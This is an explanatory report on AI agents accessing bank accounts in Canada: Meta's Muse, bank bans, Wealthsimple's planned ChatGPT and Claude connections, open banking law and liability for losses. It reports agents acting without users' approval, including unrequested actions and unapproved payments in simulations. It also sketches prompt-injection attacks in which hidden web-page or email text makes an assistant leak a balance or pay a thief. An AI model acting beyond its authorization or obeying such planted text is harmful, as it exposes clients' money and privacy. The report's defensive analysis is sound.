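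Suppose a client asks an agent like Muse to pay a $90 phone bill. The client first gives it their banking username and password, which is called credential sharing. The agent opens the bank's website and logs in. If the bank texts a security code to the client's phone, the client gives the agent that code. The agent's language model reads the page and chooses an action, such as clicking "Pay bills", and other software carries out the click. This repeats with each new page until the bill is paid. Agents that operate a browser generally work this way, though Muse may differ in the details.

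Before AI agents, budgeting apps were already using screen scraping, in which software logs in with a client's credentials and copies balances and transactions from the bank's pages. TD's *Privacy and Security* warns that customers who share these credentials may expose all of their online banking information. On its US site, TD explains that many companies have a robot "log in as you". An AI agent can also navigate pages it has never seen and press the payment button.

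A password also gives the agent much more access than it needs. The login it uses to pay the phone bill might also let it look at the mortgage, raise a transfer limit or send $3,000 to a stranger. A permissioned connection, which the client authorizes at the bank, can be limited to certain information.

Meta has built in at least two protections. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, has said that Muse keeps passwords in a "secure credential store" that the agent cannot read, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026). Nobody can trick an agent into revealing a password it cannot read, but the store doesn't limit what the agent can do once it has logged in. Schenck (2026) explains in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* that a separate agent, Sentinel, helps stop Muse from doing things online that the user has not approved. A bank cannot check from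 its side whether Sentinel worked.

### Why banks struggle to recognize agents

A client on a new laptop, the client's agent and a thief who bought the password can all enter the right password for the same account from computers the bank has never seen. A texted code should stop the thief, unless the thief can talk the client into reading it out, but it won't stop the agent, because the client wants the agent to get in.

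Bank executives admit to this problem in *Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts*, a report for the news site Axios (Mills, 2026). One said their bank struggles to tell agents apart and to know whether a customer authorized an agent or it got into the account some other way.

Fraud detection also depends partly on clients' habits. If a client always pays the same few people from a phone in Halifax, a transfer from a data centre at 3 a.m. is suspicious. Such a transfer is much less suspicious once many clients have agents that pay bills at that hour. Cleber Martins of the payments company ACI Worldwide has warned that behaviour-based detection weakens when bots make the transactions, according to Wealth Professional's *Would you let a bot trade your stocks*.

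Banks can still look for signs of automation, such as a form filled in faster than anyone could type, a mouse that never moves, or a connection from a company's data centre. The bank can then refuse the login, ask for a fingerprint, or let the visitor view the account but not make payments. Amazon has shown that a website can recognize Muse at least some of the time. ABC News reported that Amazon denied Muse access and showed users a message about "unauthorized AI". An agent that runs on the client's own laptop would probably be harder to identify.

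Strict blocking of agents can shut out many real clients through false alarms. Suppose a bank has a million logins a day, including 1,000 from agents, and its software catches 95% of the agents but wrongly flags 1% of the people. It would flag 950 agents and 9,990 people, so if it blocked every flagged login, more than nine in ten of those blocked would belong to real clients. These numbers are invented, but any bank would face the same problem as long as agents are rare. Asking for extra verification is often more sensible than locking the account, even though a cooperative client can help the agent pass it.

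Some banks are also rewriting their terms of service. A clause against AI agents may persuade honest customers not to use one, and the bank can cite it if a customer later asks for their money back, but it doesn't help the bank detect agents.

### From Muse's release to the first Canadian ban

Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026, the date on both Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) and Ortutay's report on the launch. Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, gives the month as August. By 21 October, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, Zuckerberg told analysts. Many of them may never have connected a bank, but Gangwar (2026), in *Meta wants you to trust its Muse AI with your calendar*, had reported before the launch that Muse would track expenses in users' bank accounts.

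US financial firms reacted first. In early October Rick Wurster, chief executive of the broker Charles Schwab, said the firm was stopping unauthorized agents that tried to move clients' money. On 22 October Mills reported that major US banks had detected outside agents inside customer accounts. Most of the agents had the customer's permission and password, but such access still broke most banks' rules. Some had contacted call centres or seemed to act independently of their users' instructions.

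According to the same report, Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were restricting them. Most of this came from unnamed sources. Morgan Stanley's spokesperson said on the record that the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms".

Wurster also suggested that the problem was still small. He said in an interview that Schwab blocks "not many" agents a day (quoted in Barmann, 2026, *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts*). That count can't include agents that Schwab failed to recognize, so the true number is higher, perhaps much higher.

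Royal Bank of Canada (RBC), Canada's largest bank, went from considering a ban to announcing one in about a week. Chouiekh (2026), in *RBC’s AI chief sounds the alarm over AI agents*, reported on 22 October that Bruce Ross, the bank's AI chief, was concerned about agents moving money without the right safeguards. RBC's chief executive, Dave McKay, had said earlier that week that the bank was considering blocking Muse but had not made a final decision.

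On 27 October, two senior executives, Naim Kazmi and Erica Nielsen, told staff in a memo that RBC would block personal AI agents. The fullest available account of the memo is 凤凰网's *加拿大最大银行对AI下封禁令* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's. According to that report, RBC made the decision after a full security review, and the block covers direct access to any RBC service that requires a login.

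### Which Canadian banks have acted

News reports soon disagreed about how far the other banks had gone. Global News' *AI agents banned by several of Canada's biggest banks as fears grow* reported on 28 October that some banks were banning agents while others were taking first steps to limit them. The next day, the headline of Lagerquist's *BMO, CIBC, RBC, TD Bank block personal AI agents* (2026) said the four banks were blocking agents, but the text said they had promised to. On 2 November, MobileSyrup's *Canadian banks blocking AI agents amid security concerns* (2026) said CIBC, RBC, TD and others were already blocking them. Ten days later, Strickland's *Canada's Big Banks to Block AI from Accessing Personal Bank Accounts* (2026) again described the blocking as still to come.

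Much of the confusion comes from headlines that use "block" whether a bank forbids agents in its rules, decides to keep them out, or runs software that stops them. The banks' own statements are more precise. *Some Canadian banks blocking personal AI agents amid security concerns* (The Canadian Press, 2026) has the clearest ones, from RBC and BMO. *The promise and perils of using AI agents for banking* (Forster, 2026) gives the date of TD's statement.

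| Bank | What it said, and when | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| RBC | It has decided to block personal AI agents from online banking and its other logged-in services (27 and 28 October) | Ban announced |
| BMO | It does not permit AI agents to access its digital services or execute transactions (28 October) | Ban in force as a rule |
| TD | No immediate reply on 28 October, then its own notice similar to RBC's (4 November) | Ban announced |
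| CIBC | No reply yet on 28 October; in news reports from the next day as one of the banks blocking agents | Very likely a ban, but known here only from news reports |
| Scotiabank and National Bank | No reply yet on 28 October | Unclear |

At least three of Canada's six biggest banks, and very probably four, had publicly opposed outside agents by 4 November. That fits Chouiekh's phrase "most of Canada's major banks", used on 5 November. Desjardins, a large financial cooperative based in Quebec, followed later that month. BMO had described its ban in the present tense two weeks before 12 November, so Strickland's future tense is not a good reason to think the banks were still waiting on that date.

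None of these banks appears to have lifted its ban since. The statements from BMO and RBC don't show how well the bans work. BMO's describes a rule and RBC's a decision, and neither gives the number of agents the bank has stopped. A client who gave Muse a BMO password in December would be breaking the bank's rules, but the agent might still get into the account.

### The banks' case for blocking

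RBC's memo warns that agents may do things clients don't expect. This fear is reasonable, since some of the models in Rupawalla's simulated banks made payments without proper approval. Outside banking, Meta's own employees raised concerns after Muse did things nobody had asked for, Reuters reported in *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026). In one case, a Meta employee said Muse had reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service (Ma, *This seems like an extreme privacy violation*, 2026).

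However, a reminder is much less serious than an unwanted payment, and the evidence from bank accounts is weaker. The US banks saw agents contact call centres, apparently on their own initiative. But Muse offers to call customer service, so some of those calls may have been what the customer wanted. Mills also reports that many banks generally can't tell whether a user directed an agent's activity, so they can't be sure that the agents acted on their own. There does not yet seem to be a public case of an outside agent sending a named Canadian client's money to the wrong place.

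The banks have better evidence on privacy:

- In October, Meta suspended a feature for sharing Muse conversations after sensitive documents turned up in shared chats. TechSpot's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats* explains that the web address of a shared chat could appear in searchable internet records, which helped researchers find it.
- In November, Reuters reported that Meta employees worried that Muse was mixing up conversations from different accounts and exposing private data.
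- Also in November, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, began leading an investigation by several states. MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026) says that it follows reports that Muse had shown users other people's bank balances.

The bank balances matter most here because they are the information the banks say they are protecting. If the reports are right, a client could lose their privacy even if the agent never made an unwanted payment. But the investigation doesn't prove that the reports are right, and the leaked balances might have come from documents or messages that users gave Muse. In that case, blocking Muse at the bank's login page would not have helped. The two November reports support RBC's ban, but they came after the decision and so did not cause it.

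Muse is also more exposed to prompt injection than Penny, because it browses the open web and can meet all three conditions of Willison's "lethal trifecta". Blocking its access to bank accounts removes one of the most valuable things an attacker could steal through it.

Sharing passwords with apps is also a risky habit. Banks have spent years telling customers never to give anyone their password. If customers get used to typing it into helpful apps, a criminal could steal it just by making an app that looks helpful. This is probably the banks' strongest argument, because it would hold even if Muse made no mistakes.

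The memo's remaining concern is legal liability. In *Always Practice Safe Banking*, RBC promises to reimburse customers for certain unauthorized transactions, including some that result from fraud or trickery. Suppose a client asks an agent to pay a $1,860 roofing bill, and a planted instruction makes it pay a thief instead. The client chose the agent and gave it the password, but never wanted to pay the thief. A bank would understandably rather avoid arguing over whether that payment was "unauthorized". Banning outside agents is partly a way for the bank to avoid paying for other companies' mistakes, which is a legitimate aim but a different one from protecting clients.

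### The case against blocking

Meta does not seem to have responded publicly to the Canadian bans, and detailed objections from consumer groups are hard to find. So the case against the bans has to start from what people use agents for and what the banks stand to gain.

Clients already let accountants, spouses and budgeting apps help with their money, so it seems odd that they can't choose an AI agent to do the same. ABC News found users who said Muse had cancelled forgotten subscriptions or negotiated a lower internet bill. RBC spokesperson Jeff Lanthier acknowledged that the ban might disappoint the small portion of clients who use these tools. According to Mills, several US executives also accept that customers will want agents and that the industry needs a middle ground.

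The argument from choice is most convincing when the person who chooses also bears the risk. The trading app Robinhood takes roughly this approach, letting AI agents trade for customers but warning that the agents can make errors and that customers are still responsible for watching their accounts. The argument is weaker when the bank has promised to cover part of the loss, or when the client can't judge the risk. For example, someone who signed up for Muse in September could not have known that Meta would have to suspend its sharing feature in October.

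Canadians don't seem to be demanding agents either. The Logic, a Canadian business news site, surveyed its subscribers. *Half of you don't trust AI agents with your money* (El Shennawy, 2026) reports that almost two-thirds supported the bans and almost half would not use an agent to manage their own money. People who pay for business news are not typical bank customers, so the survey is weak evidence about the country as a whole. If the same people answered both questions, at least about one in six supported the bans without ruling out using an agent. Some respondents said they would be open to the technology with proper safeguards, which suggests that they object more to how agents work today than to the idea.

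The other objection to the bans is that they protect the banks' business. Bob Hedges, a former chief data officer at Visa, argues in *Who Does the Agent Work For?* that agents could change "to whom consumers’ loyalty is directed". Suppose a client keeps $20,000 in a savings account that pays 0.5% when another institution offers 3%. Moving it would earn them $500 more a year, but many people never do. An agent could find the better rate and do the paperwork, and the bank would lose a cheap source of money. It would also lose the chance to offer the client a credit card or a mortgage every time they logged in.

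Schwab's chief executive, Wurster, came close to saying this when he told Reuters, in an interview that Barmann quotes, that the firm blocks agents because it wants "control over authentication and the experience". Authentication, which means checking who is logging in, is a security concern, but control over the experience is mostly a commercial interest. Canadian banks have the same incentive, though none has been as frank about it.

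How banks treat read-only access helps show whether they block outside agents for security or commercial reasons. An agent that can view an account but not act on it can still compare savings rates, so a bank that mainly wanted to protect its customer relationships would resist even read-only access. Mills reports that most US banks have authorized it or are moving towards it, much as they already let the budgeting program Quicken see accounts. TD describes a similar arrangement, in which an app retrieves only the information it needs after the customer authorizes it. This makes the security explanation more believable, though it doesn't rule out the commercial one. A bank that blocked outside agents even when they used a safe connection would be much harder to defend.

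Meta has commercial interests too. Zuckerberg expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's apps do, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026). If clients banked through Muse, Meta would sit between them and the bank and could steer them towards its own partners. Ending the bans might therefore not give clients an adviser that works only for them.

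On the evidence so far, the banks are right to refuse agents that log in with a client's password, because the privacy incidents are serious and the bank can't limit what such an agent does. The banks have not made a comparable case against every form of outside access. RBC's ban covers "direct access" to logged-in services, so it doesn't rule out an agent that reaches the account in another way.

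### Where Wealthsimple agrees and where it departs

Wealthsimple shares the banks' view of credential sharing. Jordan Deutsch told Chouiekh that Penny can't use screen scraping. Canada's banking regulator has similarly urged institutions to verify agents' identities and restrict their access to sensitive information.

Wealthsimple differs from the banks on what to offer instead. From early 2027, it plans to let clients see their accounts and prepare transactions through ChatGPT and Claude, with final approval still inside Wealthsimple. Deutsch's argument for Penny, that Canadians need a safer way to use AI agents, also applies here and has some merit. A client whose bank bans Muse can obey the rule, ignore it or move their money to a company with a better offer, and Wealthsimple would like them to move.

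Like the banks, Wealthsimple rejects agents that log in as the client, so its position is closer to theirs than the headlines about Penny suggested. It doesn't appear to have said whether it tries to detect and stop such agents on its website, though it would be strange for it to welcome them.

Wealthsimple tells clients to avoid sharing passwords, but some of its own links to outside accounts may depend on shared passwords. It sometimes links these accounts through Plaid or Flinks. According to TD's description of screen scraping, companies of this kind may ask for a customer's banking credentials where no permissioned connection exists. Wealthsimple could clear this up by publishing which of its links still depend on a shared password. If any do, Penny may be drawing on data that another company collected this way.

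## The planned connections to ChatGPT and Claude

From early 2027, clients will be able to connect OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude to their Wealthsimple accounts. Jordan Deutsch told The Canadian Press that the aim is "safe direct connections that don't require credential sharing".

According to Blake, clients will choose how much access each tool gets and approve each connection when they set it up, and "critical actions" will get an extra check. Chouiekh reports that clients will still have to approve any transaction within Wealthsimple.

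Wealthsimple has not explained what counts as a critical action. The extra check may be just the approval inside Wealthsimple, or it may be a further step, such as a fingerprint for a large payment. The difference matters most for actions that move no money but make a later theft easier, such as raising a transfer limit or adding a new contact. In a cautious design, both would count as critical, or outside assistants would not be able to do them at all.

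### How a client connects without sharing a password

Wealthsimple has not published the technical design. Permissioned connections usually follow a standard called OAuth, which works roughly like this for a client who wants ChatGPT to answer questions about their spending:

1. The client chooses Wealthsimple from a list of services in ChatGPT, which sends them to a login page that Wealthsimple runs.
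2. The client enters their password and security code on that page, so ChatGPT receives neither.
3. Wealthsimple shows what ChatGPT has requested. The client lets it read chequing and credit card transactions and nothing else. This set of permissions is the scope.
4. Wealthsimple sends ChatGPT a token, a long string of characters that stands for the client's permission.
5. When the client asks about restaurants, ChatGPT sends a request with the token attached. Wealthsimple's software checks that the token is still valid and that its scope covers the request, and then returns the transactions. If ChatGPT used the same token to look up an RRSP or draft a payment, the software would refuse.
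6. If the client changes their mind, they revoke the token in Wealthsimple's settings, and ChatGPT's next request fails. They don't have to change their password, and a separate connection to Claude keeps working.

A thief who stole this token could read some transactions until it expired or the client revoked it. That would be much less harmful than stealing a password, which would have opened the whole account. The limits on the token still apply if someone tricks the language model, because ordinary software at Wealthsimple checks each request.

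Tokens also solve the banks' problem of telling a client, an agent and a thief apart. Each request includes a token that Wealthsimple issued to one company for one client. If OpenAI had a security breach, Wealthsimple could cancel every ChatGPT token at once without locking any client out of its own app.

The login page is the weak point because a criminal could build an app that sends people to a convincing copy of it. Clients who are used to apps sending them to log in may not check the address closely. Starting the connection from inside the Wealthsimple app would reduce this risk.

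### What an assistant can do once connected

An assistant also needs a list of the requests it can make. Many companies now provide this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for two-way connections between data sources and AI tools. Thomas (2026) explains in *Toronto’s d1g1t Lays Foundation for AI Roadmap with Launch of MCP Server* that Anthropic created MCP. A company that uses MCP runs a program called a server, which gives the assistant a list of tools and a description of each. The assistant then makes tool calls, much as Penny presumably does inside Wealthsimple. One server can work with several assistants, so the company doesn't have to build a separate link for each.

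Wealthsimple does not appear to have said it will use MCP, but MCP would be the obvious choice. Fortune reported that Scalable Capital uses it to connect accounts to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Questrade, a Toronto brokerage that competes with Wealthsimple, announced an MCP connection at its showcase in the summer of 2026. BetaKit's *Questrade is remaking its platform for an AI-driven investing market* calls Questrade the first Canadian financial institution to offer "agentic finance features", so Wealthsimple's plan isn't new even in Canada.

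Questrade has gone further in automating trades. Investment Executive's *Tech roundup* describes a feature called Flows, in which a client explains a trading strategy in plain language and the platform builds it and carries it out automatically. If the strategy were to buy $500 of an ETF whenever it falls 3% in a day, four such days in a month would lead to $2,000 of automatic purchases. Under Wealthsimple's plan, a client who prepared the same four trades through ChatGPT would have to approve them in Wealthsimple, which is slower but gives the client a chance to stop partway through the month.

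The tools companies offer vary widely. Anthropic's directory page for one bank's connector lists mostly tools that read information, such as "getAccount" and "listCards", although one can update a transaction record. Anthropic's *PocketSmith Complete Access* lists tools that can also create and delete accounts and transactions. PocketSmith is budgeting software, so deleting an account there doesn't close a bank account, but a careless request could still delete years of records.

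Anthropic warns on both pages that it does not control developers' tools and cannot verify that they work as intended or "that they won't change". Clients should therefore not have to rely on the list of tools they saw on the first day. If Wealthsimple adds a tool that drafts wire transfers, a client who agreed only to e-Transfer drafts should have to give permission again.

A read-only scope is enough for questions about spending. A scope that includes drafts lets ChatGPT draft a $240 payment to Sam and leave it in Wealthsimple for the client to approve, but it exposes the client to any errors they miss when approving. Wealthsimple could offer a scope in between, such as one that allows drafts only to people the client has paid before. It has not published its list of scopes or said which will be the default.

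Some clients may try to connect ChatGPT to Wealthsimple before 2027 through Truthifi, a company that links financial accounts to AI tools and publishes a guide to the setup. They need a Truthifi account, a paid ChatGPT plan and ChatGPT's developer mode. Truthifi would also handle their data, which a direct connection would avoid.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic already offer

OpenAI and Anthropic both released personal finance features in 2026, but only in the United States. OpenAI announced a preview in May and extended it to a cheaper plan in June (*A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT*, 2026). Anthropic released its feature, described in *Introducing Personal Finance in Claude* (2026), on 5 November, the day Wealthsimple announced Penny. *Would you let an AI read your bank account?* (Hardy, 2026) reports that a website that tracks unreleased features published screenshots of a "Money"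 section in Claude's iPhone app on 14 September. That section was almost certainly an early version of Anthropic's feature.

| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | US subscribers on Plus and Pro | US subscribers on Pro, Max and Ultra, in a beta |
| How accounts connect | Through Plaid | Through Plaid, where the user signs in to their bank |
| What the assistant can see | Balances, transactions, investments and debts, but not full account numbers | Account names, types and last four digits, balances, credit limits and up to two years of transactions |
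| Whether it can change anything in the accounts | No | No |
| Use of conversations for training | Follows the user's general setting | None for conversations in the Personal Finance section; elsewhere, the user's general setting |
| After the user disconnects | OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days | Claude can no longer see the account's data |

Google's Gemini can also analyze spending through Google Wallet (Keverenge, 2026, *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking*).

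These features overlap with much of what Wealthsimple has announced for Penny. Anthropic's examples include finding duplicate charges and working out how much money a user will have left before payday. But Ehsan (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s Claude Can Now Read Your Bank Accounts* that Claude cannot see an IRA, a US retirement account similar to an RRSP. Someone who asked Claude to max out their retirement contributions would have to supply their contribution history.

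OpenAI has published a test of its feature, but Wealthsimple has not published one for Penny. OpenAI worked with more than 50 finance professionals on a set of difficult personal finance tasks. GPT-5.5 Thinking, the default model at launch, scored 79 out of 100, and the more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.5. Newer models have since come out. The score combines an answer's accuracy with its overall quality, so it does not show how often a user would get a wrong number. A vague but correct answer could score about the same as a well-organized answer with one bad figure.

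OpenAI also wants ChatGPT to do more than answer questions. It says users could eventually apply for a recommended credit card without leaving ChatGPT, with help from the financial software company Intuit. Anthropic promises no ads or sponsored recommendations, and its feature offers no financial products of its own.

Canadians can't use either company's feature yet. Qureshi (2026) confirms this for Claude in *Claude Adds Personal Finance Tools, but Canada Misses Out for Now*, and OpenAI lists its feature as available only in the United States. If Wealthsimple keeps to its schedule, its clients may be able to connect their accounts before either company launches its own feature in Canada. They would also be able to prepare transactions, which neither feature allows.

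### What a limited connection leaves open

Revoking a token stops new requests, but it doesn't remove data the AI company has already received. OpenAI, for example, says that disconnecting an account from its finance feature does not remove financial information from the user's past conversations, which the user has to delete separately. Wealthsimple has not said which rules will apply to data that passes through its own connection.

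The existing promises may not cover these connections. Anthropic's commitment not to train on conversations applies only to conversations in the Personal Finance section. A Canadian who connects Wealthsimple to Claude would presumably ask questions in an ordinary conversation, where their general privacy setting applies. They should check that setting before connecting, because the answer to "How much did I spend on restaurants?" may include dozens of transactions.

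Connecting an outside assistant also removes the protection of keeping Penny off the internet. ChatGPT and Claude can search the web, and many people connect them to their email, so either one could meet all three conditions of Willison's "lethal trifecta".

A read-only scope does not solve this problem, because it protects the client's money much better than their privacy. Suppose a client asks a connected assistant whether they can afford a certain hotel, and the hotel's web page contains hidden text telling the assistant to add the client's bank balance to the next web address it opens. If the attack works, the owner of that address learns the balance, even though no money has moved and every request to Wealthsimple was within the scope.

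When ChatGPT or Claude can create drafts, the approval screen has to make up for information Wealthsimple doesn't have. Suppose the café owner with the roofing bill asks Claude to find the invoice in their email and prepare the payment, and hidden text in the email leads Claude to use a thief's address. Wealthsimple would receive a draft with a name, an amount and an address, but might have no reliable way to know where the address came from. With Penny, Wealthsimple's own software could record that the address came from an uploaded invoice and warn the client.

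Wealthsimple can still see that the café has never paid this address, so a warning about new recipients would help here too. The client also approves the payment on a screen that Wealthsimple controls, so Claude cannot change what appears there. But Claude may already have told the client that everything matches the invoice, and a client who believes that may barely look at the screen.

Such a connection is safest in a conversation where the assistant has no access to the web or email. Without that access, however, clients have much less reason to prefer the connection to Penny. Its main remaining advantage is that one assistant could combine a client's Wealthsimple records with whatever the client knows or has saved about their other accounts.

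### Where consumer-driven banking stands

Wealthsimple can open its own accounts to outside assistants whenever it likes. A client whose money is at RBC or BMO depends on what the bank allows, unless the law requires the bank to share data. Canada is setting up such a law for what it calls consumer-driven banking, known in most other countries as open banking. Jackson, Mashinchi and Aljarrah (2026), writing for the Ontario Bar Association, explain that customers will direct their institution to share data with a company of their choice through an application programming interface (API), a channel software uses to exchange information.

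About nine million Canadians share financial data through screen scraping, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Parliament passed the Consumer-Driven Banking Act in March 2026, and the government published draft regulations in June, but the system was not yet running in early December.

| Part of the framework | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Law | Received royal assent in March 2026 |
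| Detailed rules | Draft published on 27 June; the 60-day comment period is over |
| Supervisor | Bank of Canada |
| Technical standards | Financial Data Exchange (FDX), named on 20 November |
| Unresolved complaints | Ombudsman for Banking Services and Investments (OBSI), named on 20 November |
| Reading data | No firm start date |
| Initiating payments | Second phase, with full implementation expected in mid-2027 |
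| Screen scraping | The Act prohibits it, but the ban is to take effect later |

The 2024 version of the framework gave oversight to the Financial Consumer Agency of Canada. The new Act moves it to the Bank of Canada, which will accredit the companies that want to receive data. McCarthy Tétrault, another law firm, says the draft rules require a public, real-time registry of participants that shows any suspended or revoked accreditation. A client could look up an AI company there before connecting it to a bank account.

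Duncan (2026), in *Canada’s proposed Consumer-Driven Banking Regulations*, reports that the rules will take effect in stages, starting with accreditation. McLauchlan (2026), in *Feds release proposed open banking regulations*, noted that there was no clear launch date when the draft came out. EconoTimes' *Canada Assigns FDX, OBSI Roles in Consumer-Driven Banking* (2026) reports that the November appointments settled who sets the technical standards and who handles complaints. But Sandle (2026), in *Canada gives open banking its rulebook as FDX becomes technical standards authority*, still described "write access", which includes the ability to start a payment, as coming later.

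The mid-2027 estimate comes from a legal analysis on Mondaq, which also describes the data-sharing phase as already under way. That can only refer to the preparations, since customers could not yet use the system. Mid-2027 looks optimistic for payments because companies still have to get accredited and connect to the banks, and the government will presumably want to see data sharing work before it lets outside software start payments.

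Screen scraping will remain legal under the Act for some time. The Act makes it an offence, according to another analysis on Mondaq, but *Canada finally about to get real-time payments, open banking* (Yahoo Finance, 2026) reports that a Department of Finance spokesperson said in January that the department would consult on a date for the ban once the framework was "fully operational". Setting up the framework first is sensible, because an immediate ban would cut off nine million people from apps they use before the replacement exists. However, screen scraping, which is risky, will probably continue after the safer method launches.

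### Whether the banks would have to admit AI tools

The framework would probably require banks to share data with some AI tools, but it would not make them accept agents like Muse in their current form. Under the draft rules, McLauchlan reports, banks would have to share account and transaction data on request. The company receiving the data would need accreditation. If OpenAI or Meta obtained it, a bank would probably have to share a customer's data with them when the customer asked, even if the bank disliked AI agents. The final rules could still add conditions for AI companies.

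An AI company might instead get the data through an accredited intermediary, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with Plaid in the United States. Whether that works in Canada will depend on what the final rules let the intermediary pass on. An AI company that received bank data without accreditation would escape much of the Bank of Canada's supervision.

The first phase only requires banks to let outside services read account data. ChatGPT could compare a client's savings rate at RBC with rates elsewhere, but RBC would not have to let it prepare a transfer. That requirement would not come until the second phase, and even then the rules could require the customer to approve each payment at the bank.

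An agent that logs in with a customer's password gains nothing from the framework. Once the ban on screen scraping takes effect, the company behind such an agent could be committing an offence. As Yahoo Finance describes it, the ban covers direct access to customer data "for the purpose of providing financial services". Analyzing someone's spending probably fits that description. Paying a phone bill for them may not, but the banks' own terms would still forbid the login.

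Penny could benefit from the framework too. If Wealthsimple took part and the final rules covered RRSPs, Penny could read a client's contributions at another bank, not just the balance. In the earlier example, it would find the missing $9,000.

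## Who bears a loss, and which rules apply

Under Wealthsimple's current terms, a client who approves a bad draft will usually bear the loss. Canada has no law written for assistants like Penny, and no court appears to have ruled on a case involving one, so the likely result depends on the client agreements and general rules about contracts, payments and investment advice. The agreements discussed here predate Penny's announcement, and Wealthsimple may change them before a wide release.

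| What goes wrong | Who probably bears the loss | What could change that |
|---|---|---|
| Penny drafts a payment to the wrong person and the client approves it | The client | The recipient returns the money, or the approval screen was wrong |
| A fraudster deceives the client into approving a payment | The client | Wealthsimple ignored clear warning signs |
| An intruder uses Penny in a stolen session | Wealthsimple | The client did not meet the security conditions |
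| Penny's answer leads to an unsuitable trade | The client | Penny recommended the investment |
| Penny's answer leads to an RRSP overcontribution | The client | A court finds that the client could reasonably rely on the answer |

### The companies behind the app

Wealthsimple is a group of companies with different regulators. Wealthsimple Payments Inc. provides the chequing account, according to Wealthsimple's *Chequing Account User Agreement*. Wealthsimple Payments appoints Wealthsimple Investments Inc. to handle e-Transfers, bill payments and wires on its behalf.

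Wealthsimple Investments also runs the self-directed accounts. Wealthsimple's *Automated Investing Disclosure* describes the company as a registered investment dealer and a member of the Canadian Investment Regulatory Organization (CIRO), the industry's self-regulatory body. According to the *Client Account Agreement*, Wealthsimple Investments holds the assets in managed accounts, and an affiliate, Wealthsimple Inc., manages them.

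| Company | Its part in what Penny does | Main regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Wealthsimple Payments Inc. | Chequing accounts, card purchases, transfers between clients | Bank of Canada; FINTRAC, the anti-money-laundering agency |
| Wealthsimple Investments Inc. | Self-directed trades; e-Transfers, bills and wires | CIRO and the provincial securities regulators |
| Wealthsimple Inc. | Managed portfolios | Provincial and territorial securities regulators |

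A fourth company, SimpleTax Software Inc., provides the tax software, according to Wealthsimple's *Legal Disclaimers*. A request to "max out my RRSP by March" could therefore involve all four, with tax data from one, cash from another and an investment account at a third. Wealthsimple's AI disclosure refers only to "Wealthsimple", so a client with a complaint may not know which of the four companies is responsible for Penny's answer.

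The Bank of Canada supervises how payment companies manage operational risk and protect clients' funds, and FINTRAC looks for money laundering. Neither regulator settles a client's dispute over who pays for a mistaken e-Transfer.

### A payment to the wrong person

Suppose Penny picks Sam the plumber instead of Sam the roommate, and the client approves the $240 payment. Under the chequing agreement, Wealthsimple's job is to carry out the client's instructions, and it accepts liability only for direct losses from its own gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Gross negligence is carelessness well beyond an ordinary mistake, so confusing two contacts once probably wouldn't qualify. It might be gross negligence if Wealthsimple left Penny switched on for a week after learning that it often confused contacts.

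The client could argue that Penny made the mistake, because they had asked it to pay their roommate. But if the approval screen showed the plumber's full name, Wealthsimple can answer that the client confirmed that payment. The client has a much better case if the screen showed the roommate and the money went to the plumber, because they never approved the payment that Wealthsimple made. A screenshot of the draft would be valuable evidence.

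The exclusions in the agreement may not be enforceable in every case. Ontario's consumer protection law implies a promise that services will be of reasonably acceptable quality, and a business can't remove that promise by contract. In Quebec, a business can't exclude its liability to consumers for its own acts. Courts elsewhere in Canada can also refuse to enforce an unconscionable exclusion. It is an open question how these rules apply to a payment or trade that software drafted and a person approved.

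The client can also try to recover the money from the plumber. Canadian law generally lets people reclaim money they paid by mistake, although a recipient who spent it in good faith may have a defence. A careful plumber might ignore a direct request, because fraudsters also claim to have sent money by mistake. The *Consumer Bulletin* of the Ombudsman for Banking Services and Investments (OBSI) warns that such transfers are almost always fraudulent and advises people who are unsure to contact their bank. It therefore makes sense to go through both institutions.

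The payer is better off if the plumber is also a Wealthsimple client. The agreement lets the company reverse a transfer between clients that went to the wrong recipient, but only at its "sole discretion". If the plumber has already spent the money, they may owe Wealthsimple the full amount, which the company can take from their other accounts there. This wording dates from March 2026, so Wealthsimple Pay, which launched in November, may have different terms.

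The agreement treats a confirmation as correct unless the client objects in writing within 15 days. It also lets either holder of a joint account give instructions without telling the other, so one holder's careless approval can cost both of them money.

### A payment to a fraudster

In a scam, the genuine client logs in and approves the payment, so checking the client's identity does not stop it. Interac, whose network connects nearly 300 financial institutions, told a House of Commons committee in June 2026 that fraud had become harder to fight.

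Wealthsimple's *Account Guarantee* repays clients for some fraud, but not for a transaction they consented to or authorized "in any way". The chequing agreement also warns that fraudulent transfers between clients may leave the victim with no recourse. The guarantee excludes corporate accounts, which is another obstacle for the café owner who paid the thief's address on the roofer's invoice. RBC's promise is broader on paper because it covers some transactions that result from trickery.

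HillNotes' *Online Banking Fraud* (2025), a briefing from the Library of Parliament, puts Canadians' fraud losses in 2024 at more than $638 million and the share of victims who report fraud to the authorities at only 5% to 10%. If victims who don't report lost as much on average, the total would be between $6.4 billion and $12.8 billion. The true total is probably lower, because people have more reason to report a large loss than a small one.

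Canada has no general rule that a payment company must repay someone who was tricked into approving a payment. The United Kingdom has had one since October 2024, which requires repayment of up to £85,000 for most domestic bank transfers. Canada's 2025 budget bill, C-15, contained new measures against consumer fraud. Dawood and Fichman-Goldberg (2025), in *Brief of the Public Interest Advocacy Centre to the Standing Committee*, called them an important first step but asked for amendments. *Submission to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology* (2026) describes Democracy Watch's call for changes that would protect bank customers effectively. The C-15 measures amend the Bank Act, so even a stronger version would not automatically cover a company that is not a bank.

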